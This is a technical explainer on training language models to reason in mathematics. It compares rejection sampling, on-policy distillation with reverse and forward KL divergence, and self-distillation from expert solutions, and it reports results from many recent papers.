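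Drawing more samples at a higher temperature can produce more solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Temperature is a setting that flattens the model's probabilities when raised above 1 and sharpens them when lowered below 1. When Zelikman and colleagues raised it from near zero to 0.5 or 0.7, more solutions had this flaw, the written steps degenerated into nonsense, and the resulting models were worse. Hints carry a similar risk, since a model that knows the answer can attach it to any argument. Singh and colleagues left hints out of ReST-EM after early trials with them produced many more such solutions.

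STaR's traces became more convincing on average. Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, and they were 30% more likely to rank STaR's explanation above the untrained model's. They judged how well each explanation justified the answer, so their rankings don't show whether the model used the explanation to reach it. A stricter check, such as testing each calculation, can improve the validity of the traces, but it can't show whether the model used them either.

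### Easy problems and repeated solutions

With 64 samples per problem, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time yields about 58 accepted solutions, while one that it solves 2% of the time yields about one. The training set therefore consists mostly of solutions to problems the model already solves most of the time. In Chaudhry's mixed set of 100 problems, the 34 that were hard for the model produced only 595 of the 7,961 accepted samples. Most of GRPO's improvement came on hard problems, where rejection sampling gained almost nothing.

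The simplest remedy is to limit the number of solutions kept for each problem. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten, which would reduce the imbalance in the example above from about 45 to 1 to about 8 to 1. Chaudhry set no limit and acknowledges that doing so might have narrowed the gap with GRPO. Removing the problems that the model always or never solved did not help, because the easier of the remaining problems still supplied most of the samples.

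Repeated training on successes can also make a model's solutions more alike. Xiong and colleagues tracked this by measuring entropy, or how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. Relaxing the limit on how far one update could raise a token's probability kept entropy higher and improved the later results.

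Yuan and colleagues also increased variety by pooling accepted solutions from several models. LLaMA-7B reached 49.3% on GSM8K with the pooled set, compared with 41.7% using only its own solutions. Some of the other models were larger, and the student did better even though its training data was no longer fully on-policy.

### Stale samples

Training a model on its own samples can harm it even without a filter. In Thinking Machines' test, Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions after SFT on its own answers. In the policy-gradient formula, training on every answer is the same as giving every sample a reward of 1. The expected update is then exactly zero, because a model's outputs cannot all become more probable at once.

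Thinking Machines attributes the decline to random differences between batches. This is plausible but incomplete, since later batches come from the original model and should also pull the student back towards it. Gradually lowering the learning rate eventually stopped the decline but did not restore the original score. The test shows that training on a model's own text can do harm, but its prompts were chat and instruction-following tasks, not reasoning problems, so it does not show how much accuracy a model would lose by training on a filtered mathematics set.

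Zhao and colleagues tested staleness on mathematics. They wanted to shorten the traces of models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, so their check accepted only correct solutions of at most 3,500 tokens. With new samples at every step, the 7-billion-parameter model's average length over five tests fell from 8,199 tokens to 2,454, while its accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 72.8%. ThinkPrune, a reinforcement-learning method with a similar length limit, reached 69.7% accuracy at 4,188 tokens.

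For comparison, the researchers collected 50 steps' worth of samples at a time, using the same filter, and trained on each batch once before sampling again. On MATH-500, the traces became only slightly shorter and accuracy fell substantially. Sampling at temperatures below 1 also damaged the model, even with new samples at every step, because the training text no longer matched the model's own probabilities.

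A filter that favours short solutions may be unusually sensitive to old data. Singh and colleagues drew each round's samples at a temperature of 0.7 and used them for a whole training run, and their models still improved. But they started from pretrained models that had a lot of room to improve, whereas Zhao and colleagues were trying to preserve an ability that was already strong.

The direct remedy is to resample often, but this is slow because a model generates text one token at a time. Weighting old samples by the probability ratio allows more updates per batch. Xiong and colleagues found that the weights also need clipping, since RAFT with unclipped weights did worse than RAFT with no weights.

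## A teacher that scores the student's own attempts

Frequent resampling keeps a model's training text up to date, but a check of the final answer gives one verdict on a whole attempt, and a problem the model never solves contributes nothing. On-policy distillation replaces the check with a teacher model that scores every token the student writes, in failed attempts as well as successful ones. One round works as follows:

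1. The student writes solutions to a batch of problems, as it would in use.
2. The teacher processes the same text and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token after the student's prefix.
3. A program compares the two models' probabilities.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions.
5. The updated student writes the next batch.

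The teacher scores each of the student's attempts in one pass rather than writing its own, which takes much less compute. As in DAgger, the student gets expert guidance in states it has reached itself.

### The objective and its shortcut

The comparison uses the KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token $v$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

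It is zero when the two are identical, and swapping them changes the result. With the student first it is called reverse KL, and with the teacher first, forward KL. On-policy distillation usually minimises reverse KL, added up over the prefixes $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ in the student's own text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

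Storing the probabilities of a whole vocabulary at every position of a long trace takes a lot of memory, so most implementations look only at the token the student drew. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, give a gradient equivalent to

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A_t\, g_t\big], \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t), \qquad A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

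Here $g_t$ is the direction in weight space that raises the drawn token's log-probability fastest. Training steps against the loss gradient, so it raises the probability of tokens with a positive score $A_t$ and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. This is the policy gradient from rejection sampling, except that each token gets its own score instead of one pass or fail applying to the whole solution.

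The formula ignores a token's effect on later prefixes, whereas the exact gradient would also credit the token with the scores of all the tokens that follow. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this simplification gives an unbiased estimate for a fixed prefix but a biased one for the whole sequence. However, the estimate is much less noisy. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive worst-case bounds on its variance that grow with $T^2$, where $T$ is the trace length, compared with $T^4$ for the exact version. Making a trace ten times as long multiplies the first bound by 100 and the second by 10,000. Thinking Machines tried including the scores of later tokens and saw no improvement.

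### One token after a slip

Suppose the student has just written "3 × 17 = 41" and can either carry on with the addition or start rechecking the product.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score if the student draws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.95 |
| Recheck | 0.3 | 0.9 | +1.10 |

The average score is 0.7 × (−1.95) + 0.3 × 1.10 = −1.03. This is the negative of the reverse KL, so the divergence from student to teacher is about 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence from teacher to student is 0.1 × (−1.95) + 0.9 × 1.10, or about 0.79 nats.

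The student could not learn this from flawless expert traces. The teacher also scores the slip itself. If the student gave 41 a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.001, 41 scores −5.3. The final 333 may receive almost no penalty, because it follows correctly from what comes before. Thinking Machines shows a real case in which a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The tokens that begin the misguided lines of thought receive the heaviest penalties, and the wrong answer at the end receives none.

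If the student's probability of rechecking falls to 0.001, the reverse KL rises to 2.29. It can't exceed 2.30 however rare rechecking becomes, because it penalises the student for giving high probability to something the teacher gives low probability. The forward KL rises to 5.89 and has no upper limit, because it penalises the student for giving too little probability to something the teacher makes likely.

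This also affects how fast the student learns. In the original case, the gradient with respect to the log-odds between the two options is about the same size for both divergences, 0.64 for reverse KL and 0.60 for forward KL. When the student's probability of rechecking is 0.001, the forward KL gradient rises to 0.90, but the reverse KL gradient falls to 0.009. A student that almost never rechecks will therefore learn to do so very slowly from its own samples, even if the teacher nearly always rechecks.

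### Who writes the text and which divergence

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, chose reverse KL because a small student cannot reproduce everything a large teacher might write. Forward KL makes such a student spread its probability thinly, including over text the teacher would never produce, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on a few kinds of text the teacher often produces. They trained students with 120 million to 7 billion parameters to follow instructions, and these nearly always outscored students trained on the teacher's text. On one test rated by GPT-4, for example, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 76.4, compared with 73.6 when trained on the teacher's text and 79.0 for the teacher.

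*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, introduced a more general method called GKD, which lets a developer choose the divergence and the source of the text separately. In one test, the teacher and student were copies of the same T5 model. The teacher had been fine-tuned and scored 20.5% on GSM8K, while the student started at 14.4%. Students that learned from their own text did better than those that learned from fixed text, and also outscored the teacher.

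Minimising reverse KL over whole sequences requires text from the student, and minimising forward KL requires text from the teacher, so it is easy to confuse the effect of the divergence with the effect of the text source. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, separated the two by defining the loss one token at a time, which allows all four combinations of divergence and text source. They distilled larger Qwen3 models into Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems and measured the student's entropy.

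Reverse KL lowered entropy and forward KL raised it, whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. Switching from the teacher's text to the student's raised entropy slightly, but the effect of the divergence was two to three times as large. On-policy distillation has a reputation for making a model's output less varied, and in these runs reverse KL was responsible. Each combination had only one run, but the pattern held for three teachers. The two divergences push the student in nearly the same direction once it is close to the teacher, so the choice between them matters most when student and teacher are far apart.

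This matters for the dispute over hand-written traces because comparing SFT with ordinary on-policy distillation changes both the training text and the divergence. SFT on a teacher's samples minimizes forward KL on the teacher's text, while on-policy distillation minimizes reverse KL on the student's own text. If a student does better with on-policy distillation, the gain may come from practice on its own prefixes, from reverse KL, or from both.

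### Results and costs

The Chinese company Alibaba used the method on a large scale in 2025. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), six smaller Qwen3 models first trained on text from larger ones, then wrote their own responses and moved towards the probabilities of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. Thinking Machines reproduces the report's comparison of what can follow that first phase:

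| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' text | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results for a tenth of the computing time, although the figure presumably leaves out the cost of making the teacher.

Thinking Machines tried to replicate this with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 solutions by QwQ brought the model to 60% on AIME, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the fine-tuned model's score to 70%. The company extrapolated from the SFT scores and estimated that SFT alone would need about two million solutions to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation needs 9 times less computation than the additional SFT if the solutions already exist, and 30 times less if a teacher has to write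 them. Nobody ran the longer SFT, so the saving depends on the trend continuing. The company's figures also imply that writing the first 400,000 solutions and training on them took about seven times as much computation as the distillation that followed.

Another of the company's experiments shows more clearly what token-level scores add. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up with its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, whereas reinforcement learning had needed 70. It also came close to the teacher after 5,120 attempts at a single problem, although reinforcement learning on one problem often just teaches a model to memorise the answer. But the copy could learn quickly only because reinforcement learning had already found a good policy for it to imitate.

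That division of labour became common in 2026. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash train a separate specialist in each field with reinforcement learning, then distil the specialists into one student using text the student writes itself. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses more than ten such teachers. The teachers are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model. GLM-5 uses an earlier version of itself as the teacher, to recover abilities that later training has weakened.

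### The mismatch moves to the teacher

On-policy distillation removes the gap between the prefixes a student trains on and those it produces in use. But the teacher must then give probabilities after prefixes it would rarely write itself. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this reversed exposure bias.

In the pen problem, the student learned to recheck because the teacher gave rechecking a probability of 0.9. But a teacher may tend to continue an error, as the models in the running-total experiments did. If the teacher gave rechecking a probability of only 0.2 after "3 × 17 = 41", training would lower the student's probability from 0.3, and the student would recheck less often.

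Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, tested how well a teacher model continues a student's text. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model began solutions to AIME problems, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family finished them. As the student's part got longer, the teacher reached the right answer less often and gave a lower probability to its most likely next token. The teacher stayed much more confident when continuing its own partial solutions, so length alone does not explain the decline.

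In a similar test, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, cut off student attempts at different points and measured how much accuracy improved when the teacher took over. It improved by 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens but only 2 after 16,000. Part of this decline would occur even if the teacher were familiar with this kind of text, because the test used only attempts longer than 16,000 tokens. The student had probably gone wrong in many of these, and even a perfect teacher finds it hard to rescue a solution after so many mistakes.

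Training runs with different length limits show more directly that long attempts are a problem. Li and colleagues got the best results with limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. At 10,000 and 15,000, accuracy levelled off or declined, and training became unstable late in the run. With the longest limit, the student's entropy rose first at the ends of its solutions and then at progressively earlier positions. Liu and colleagues' students improved up to 9,000 tokens, levelled off around 16,000 and got worse at 39,000. The teacher's guidance is least reliable in long traces, where exposure bias is also supposed to do the most damage.

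### Correcting an error or continuing it

In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when most of the student's prefixes are wrong. They picked 904 competition problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved at most three-quarters of the time, and used a 4-billion-parameter teacher. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even though the student kept moving closer to the teacher. By a sign test, the probability of eight declines by chance is less than 1%.

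The evidence is weaker than that suggests. One of the eight configurations had no teacher, and another imitated reference solutions, so neither was on-policy distillation. The main test had only 30 problems, and the untrained student scored 46.7% on one run and 40.0% on two others. Three training runs with the same settings changed accuracy by −20.0, −6.7 and 0 percentage points. A lucky score for the untrained student would make every method look harmful. The researchers therefore claim only that the direction of the change was consistent. They did not check whether the teacher favoured continuing the errors.

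In another experiment, the same training code raised a half-billion-parameter Qwen model from 43.6% to 48.2% on GSM8K, a gain too large to be chance on 1,319 problems. That experiment used a different student and easier problems, so it shows that the code was sound but not why the hard problems caused trouble. At the least, a developer should not assume that problems the student fails are the best ones for on-policy distillation.

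Evidence is firmer that a teacher can score bad text highly when the text repeats itself. Once a student has written the same sentence several times, the teacher also gives another repetition a high probability, and the two models agree at nearly every token. Gu and colleagues noticed in 2023 that small students could get high scores by repeating phrases. Fu and colleagues show a mathematics solution in which the student is stuck in a loop and the teacher's probabilities match the student's. Thinking Machines had described reverse KL as "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher would probably behave the same way. Loops are an exception that matters in practice, since the teacher will continue a loop that it might never have started.

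### When one token misleads

The usual implementation scores each position using only the token the student sampled, which saves compute but sometimes makes the scores erratic. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, most tokens received a negative score at the start of training, so the student mostly learned what to avoid. The few positive scores could go to filler words.

A teacher can give a student's token a low score just because the two models divide the same text into tokens differently. For example, the student may build the tag that opens its reasoning from three tokens where the teacher would use three others. The teacher then gives the student's first token a very low probability, although both models are writing the same tag. Plain on-policy distillation raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's average on five mathematics tests from 28.2% to 36.4%, while distillation that ignored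 such special tokens raised it to 40.7%.

Zhang and colleagues traced a breakdown to the token that ends a response. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and its teacher, JustRL-1.5B, tended to use different end tokens. In one batch, the student's end token had a score of −22.5, meaning the teacher gave it a probability about six billion times lower than the student did. Training therefore made the student less likely to stop. The student almost never sampled the teacher's end token, so it did not learn to use that token instead. Its responses became longer and more repetitive, while its agreement with the teacher stayed high.

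The model computes every token's probability with the same weights, so an extreme score on one token also changes the probabilities of the others. Across Zhang and colleagues' training runs, only about half of the tokens moved in the direction of their own score. When an update used a single position, nearly all of them did.

The table compares four of the proposed remedies with plain on-policy distillation, using results from each team's own experiments. Three come from teams already discussed, and the fourth comes from *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The gains are not comparable across methods because the models and tests differ.

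| Source | Change to the method | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Compare the models over all the teacher's likeliest tokens | 5.3 points |
| Xing and colleagues | Use forward KL where the models disagree sharply, and let the teacher write some openings | 3.1 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Use forward KL where the student neglects the teacher's favourite tokens | 1.4 to 2.5 points |
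| Liu and colleagues | Reward tokens after which the teacher is more confident | 2.6 points |

Most of Fu and colleagues' gain disappears if the comparison also leaves out special tokens, since that change alone adds 4.3 points. Forward KL by itself doesn't solve the problem either. When Xing and colleagues applied it everywhere, using only the teacher's most likely tokens, their student's average on three competitions fell from 41.3% to 1.4%. They think leaving out the rest of the vocabulary distorted the updates.

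Wang and colleagues have the teacher write as well as score. When the teacher finds a student's step too improbable, their method returns to where the error began and has the teacher continue from there. The training text keeps the student's mistaken step, adds a transition and then gives the teacher's correction, much like "3 × 17 = 41, no, that is 51". Ordinary SFT on these texts improved average results by about 3%. This trains the student to recover from its own errors without requiring the teacher to reason from a long flawed prefix.

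### A teacher the student can follow

A better teacher does not always produce a better student. Li and colleagues distilled two teachers into DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model. The student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and the first teacher, JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model after reinforcement learning. It did not improve when the teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B.

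Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the larger teacher gave the correct one the higher average score about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL. Li and colleagues argue that it still had nothing new to teach the student, because both had learned from the same data. When they used JustRL as the student instead, training with either DeepSeek model as the teacher lowered its performance to about where it had been before reinforcement learning, even though one of those teachers outscored JustRL. On-policy distillation trains the student to copy the teacher's policy, even if the teacher's way of solving problems is worse.

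The student also has to start fairly close to the teacher. With JustRL as the teacher and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student, scoring only the token the student drew worked about as well as comparing many tokens, so the brittleness that other teams found probably depends on how far apart the models are. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which started farther from its teacher, Qwen3-4B, learned much more from on-policy distillation if it first trained on 200,000 of the teacher's solutions. That training also gave the student extra data, so the better starting point may not explain all of the gain. But the result is consistent with reverse KL, which can hardly raise the probability of something the student never does.

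This is why both Qwen and Thinking Machines begin with SFT on outside traces. Those traces make new methods likely enough for the student to sample them, and feedback on its own attempts then makes the methods more reliable. Using both kinds of training in that order works better than choosing one.

### What the method requires

The teacher must be better than the student in some respect, but it need not be larger. The 2026 systems use strong specialists of the same size as the student, which must first be trained, usually with reinforcement learning. The teacher must also provide its probabilities for text it did not write. Anyone with the weights of an open model can compute these, but the standard method cannot use a service that returns only finished answers. Simple forms of on-policy distillation also require the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens. *A Survey of On-Policy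 Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a proposed variant, OmniOPD, that works without the teacher's raw output scores.

Neither a mathematician with a stack of worked solutions nor a program that prints every carry meets any of these requirements. They can't assign a probability to each token of a student's attempt. To use their solutions in on-policy distillation, a developer needs a model that can turn them into token-by-token guidance.

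## Expert solutions rewritten by the student

The student itself can turn worked solutions into guidance when given the solution in its prompt. This is most useful for problems the student never solves, because rejection sampling yields no correct samples for them. A developer who already has the strongest available model also has no better teacher to use, but an expert may have published a solution.

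Explaining a solution is easier than finding one. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) retested Qwen3 models, using different prompts, on difficult MATH problems that the models had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. The table gives the share of new attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Problem only | With a solution to another problem | With the solution to this problem |
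|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.9% | 1.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1% | 1.7% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 1.4% | 58.6% |

The models clearly used the content of the solution, since a solution to another problem hardly helped. But a third of the improved answers closely reproduced the supplied text, and judges considered only 45.7% of them self-contained. Such answers may be poor training data for a student that will have to work without the solution.

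### Omitted steps and faked steps

Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, distinguish two faults in such training text. The first, which they call a didactic shortcut, occurs when the expert leaves out steps that a human reader can fill in. In one of their examples, a geometry solution relies on an angle being acute without showing why it is. The terse answer to the pen problem, "23 × 17 − 48 = 343", similarly leaves out the product 391.

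The second fault comes from the model. Because it has the solution in front of it, it may write the result of each step without deriving it, which Mendes and colleagues call a rationalisation shortcut. For example, if the solution contains 391, the model might write "23 × 17 is a little under 400, so there are 391 pens". The sentence is true, but a student that learns to write this way will have to guess the number when it has no solution to copy from.

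When the student rewrites an expert's solution, it can fill gaps in the reasoning but also add new ones, and checking the final answer doesn't detect either kind of gap. STaR's hints are even riskier because they show the model only the answer.

### Writing the training text

Mendes and colleagues designed DAIL (Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning) to address both faults. They tested it on two sets of problems. The first contains the 417 of 903 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed in all 32 attempts. The solutions came from an online mathematics community. The model could probably have solved some of these problems with more attempts, since a model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an even chance of failing 32 times in a row.

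The second set contained 669 olympiad proof problems with solutions by Evan Chen, a coach of the American olympiad team. A proof has no final answer for a program to check, so ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards cannot use these problems. The researchers used the set to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in thinking mode.

For Qwen2.5, it was enough to put the solution in the prompt and ask for a full derivation that never mentioned it. The rewritten solutions were about four times as long as the originals. Qwen3 kept referring to the solution anyway, and it corrected itself less often than usual. For Qwen3, the researchers therefore used what they call mixed policy rollouts, which build the text one token at a time:

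1. The student, which sees only the problem, proposes a token.
2. A frozen copy of the same model, which also sees the solution, computes the probability of that token.
3. If the probability is at least 0.8, the token goes into the trace.
4. Otherwise the copy draws a token from its own probabilities, and that one goes in instead.
5. Both continue from the new prefix.

The pen problem is far too easy to need this, but it shows how the rule works. The probabilities are invented.

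| End of the text so far | Student proposes | Copy's probability for it | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 17 = | 340 | 0.98 | 340 (student's) |
| 3 × 17 = | 41 | 0.001 | 51 (copy's) |
| 340 + 51 = 391. | So | 0.45 | Then (copy's) |

In the last row, the copy takes over only because it gives no single token a high probability. At most one token can have a probability of 0.8 or higher at each step, so the student's proposal is kept only if the copy would usually have written the same thing. Taken literally, the rule produces text very close to the copy's own, except that the copy's high-probability choices become slightly more likely. The 1% threshold in Kim and colleagues' jointly written traces left both models much more freedom.

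Mendes and colleagues nevertheless found that mixed rollouts worked better than direct rewriting for Qwen3-8B, though slightly worse for Qwen2.5. They attribute the gain to preserving the student's natural reasoning patterns. Because the threshold is so high, a likelier explanation may be that the rule suppressed some of the copy's rarer choices, including stray mentions of the solution.

They also cut every Qwen3 trace off after 256 tokens, because a full trace could run to tens of thousands. The Qwen3 students therefore never trained on a complete proof, only on the opening, where the model works out how to approach the problem.

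### A loss that discourages faked steps

Ordinary SFT on the rewritten text would teach the faked steps along with the sound ones. DAIL instead compares the student with two frozen copies of the original model. One gets the full solution, while the other gets only the final answer, if there is one, and a list of intermediate results extracted by a program, such as 340, 51 and 391. The second copy tends to jump from one result to the next because it lacks the argument connecting them.

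Let $\pi_{\text{sol}}$ be the copy with the solution and $\pi_{\text{res}}$ the copy with only the results. The loss, added up over the positions of the rewritten text, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{sol}}\big) - \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{res}}\big)\Big]$$

Lowering it moves the student towards the first copy and away from the second. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.1. At a single position, the loss is smallest when the student gives each token $v$ a probability proportional to

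$$\pi_{\text{sol}}(v)^{1/(1-\gamma)}\;\pi_{\text{res}}(v)^{-\gamma/(1-\gamma)}$$

Suppose the model can either work out a product or state it directly. The copy with the solution works it out 70% of the time, and the copy with only the results does so 10% of the time. The student that minimizes this loss works it out 77% of the time, so the second copy has a fairly small effect.

DAIL is off-policy because a copy of the student with extra information helps write the text before training starts. Mendes and colleagues also tried an on-policy version, but the student learned extremely slowly from so few problems.

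### More problems solved in many attempts, few gains in one

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of problems. IMO-AnswerBench contains 400 olympiad problems with short answers, and BeyondAIME contains 100 problems as hard as the last few in an AIME exam. Each cell gives accuracy with one attempt, then pass@128, the probability that at least one of 128 attempts is correct.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | BeyondAIME | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
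|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% / 33.5% | 4.1% / 41.0% | 9.8% / 51.7% |
| GRPO on the 417 problems | 7.7% / 32.8% | 4.2% / 40.0% | 9.0% / 53.3% |
| GRPO with hints from the solutions | 8.0% / 30.8% | 3.3% / 36.0% | 11.0% / 46.7% |
| GRPO on over 40,000 other problems | 7.7% / 27.8% | 4.9% / 27.0% | 12.0% / 41.7% |
| DAIL | 6.4% / 37.8% | 4.3% / 46.0% | 8.8% / 63.3% |

DAIL had the best pass@128 on all three tests, but with one attempt it did slightly worse than the original model on two of them. The higher pass@128 doesn't help someone who asks the model a question once, but it matters if a program can pick out the correct attempt or if later reinforcement learning makes the occasional successes more reliable.

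More varied answers can also raise pass@128. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the correct answer for about 12% of problems. The researchers did not check whether the steps behind the correct answers were valid.

Plain SFT on the expert solutions or on STaR-style rationalisations made the model worse at new problems than before training. Yet SFT on the expert solutions, or on the rewritten ones, gave the highest scores on the 417 training problems. DAIL scored lower on those problems but higher on new ones. This is unusually direct evidence that a model can learn to reproduce correct expert solutions without learning to solve similar problems.

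DAIL changes both the text and the loss, so it is harder to tell which change made the difference. On BeyondAIME, training the student to imitate only the copy with the solution raised pass@128 from 41% to 44%, and moving away from the other copy added two more points, or two problems out of 100. Imitating the copy with only the results instead lowered the score to 38%, as the theory predicts.

The researchers tested the Qwen3 models by stopping their thinking at between 512 and 4,096 tokens and asking for an answer. The trained models did about as well as the untrained ones did with twice as many tokens. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, training raised single-attempt accuracy by less than a point at the three shorter limits and lowered it by 0.4 points at the longest. GPQA questions have four options, so pass@128 is not very informative there.

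The student has to be capable enough to explain what the expert did. DAIL left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@128 on BeyondAIME at 24% and slightly lowered its single-attempt accuracy, while DeepSeek's reasoning version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama improved from 45% to 57% at the longest limit. Training on a strong teacher's traces can still work better than DAIL. With the same number of training tokens per example, traces from Qwen3-235B raised a student's pass@128 to 55% at the longest limit, compared with 49% for DAIL. DAIL did better at the shortest limit.

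### A copy that scores the student's attempts

A model that sees the solution can also serve as the teacher in on-policy distillation, where the student does the writing. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) named this on-policy self-distillation in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. The student sees only the problem, and the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees the solution. If the student writes "3 × 17 = 41" and the solution contains the correct product, the teacher should favour 51. Because the teacher writes nothing, it cannot add faked steps to the training text, but its probabilities may still favour a jump to a result given in the solution.

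Zhao and colleagues capped how much any one vocabulary item could add to the loss, so that stylistic words wouldn't dominate it. Qwen3-1.7B trained this way outperformed the same model trained with GRPO, even though its attempts were limited to 1,024 tokens and GRPO's to 16,000. The rewards soon stopped varying in more than half of GRPO's batches, so the model could learn nothing from them.

Qiu and Agarwal's audit casts doubt on whether the solution causes gains like these. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and switched thinking mode on or off separately for the copy and the student. When both used the same mode, training brought no lasting improvement. The gains were largest when the copy had thinking on and the student had it off. With those settings, students scored higher when the copy saw only the problem than when it also saw the solution, by 1.4, 15.2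 and 8.6 points respectively. Only the 1.4-point gap could be due to chance.

The student was apparently learning to do, without a thinking block, what the same model already did with one. The main runs lasted only 100 updates each and used one model family, but they show why any such method needs a control in which the teacher doesn't see the solution.

The problem may be that the copy reaches the answer by starting again from the solution, without noticing where the student went wrong. In another of their tests, seeing the solution raised the copy's success rate by 22 to 26 points when it had to continue an attempt that already contained an error. But when the researchers asked it whether a partial attempt was correct so far, it recognised only 13% to 26% of the flawed ones.

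If so, pointing out the student's error should work better than supplying the whole solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes such a comparison by Kara and Ersoy. The student scored 5.27 points higher when the copy saw a critique matched to the student's steps than when it saw the reference solution. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) proposes another alternative, showing the copy the structure of the solution without the full text.

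### Learning new skills from demonstrations

The same idea has had clearer success outside mathematics. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used it to teach models new skills from expert examples. One task was to choose the right software tool for a request and call it correctly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did this 42% of the time on its own and 100% of the time when shown the expert's example. The researchers read 50 of the traces the model wrote after seeing the example and judged the reasoning valid in all of them.

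They then compared three ways of using this copy as a teacher. Students trained on its finished text, or on its probabilities over that text, did better than students trained on the expert examples. Students that wrote their own attempts and learned from the copy's probabilities at each position did best. The teacher was the same in all three, so this supports the claim that training on the student's own prefixes matters, at least for this task.

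The method also preserved written reasoning when the training data contained none. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, scored 31.2% on a set of medical questions. SFT on examples without reasoning lowered its score to 23.5% and shortened its responses from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Self-distillation on the same examples instead raised the score to 43.7%, with responses of 4,180 tokens.

Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. It also requires a model that can learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter student did worse than with SFT, while students with 7 and 14 billion parameters did four and seven points better. Some students began their responses with phrases such as "Based on the text", although they had been given no such text. The researchers also found it hard to train a model that did not write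 traces to write them.

The models had not been specifically trained for the medical and tool-use tasks. Qwen3 had already had extensive training in mathematics, which may be why Qiu and Agarwal found that the solutions added so little.

### Repairing one step

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference solution more sparingly. The model compares its own failed attempt with the solution, finds the first wrong step and rewrites only that step. SFT then trains the model on the steps before the mistake, followed by the rewritten step. If the attempt began "20 × 17 = 340, 3 × 17 = 41", the training text would be only "20 × 17 = 340, 3 × 17 = 51".

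The result resembles a DAgger label because it gives a correct action in a situation the student reached by itself. Most replacements are under 200 tokens, while whole attempts average nearly 7,000, so almost all the training text is the student's own. This training teaches the student to avoid the mistake but doesn't show it how to recover after making one.

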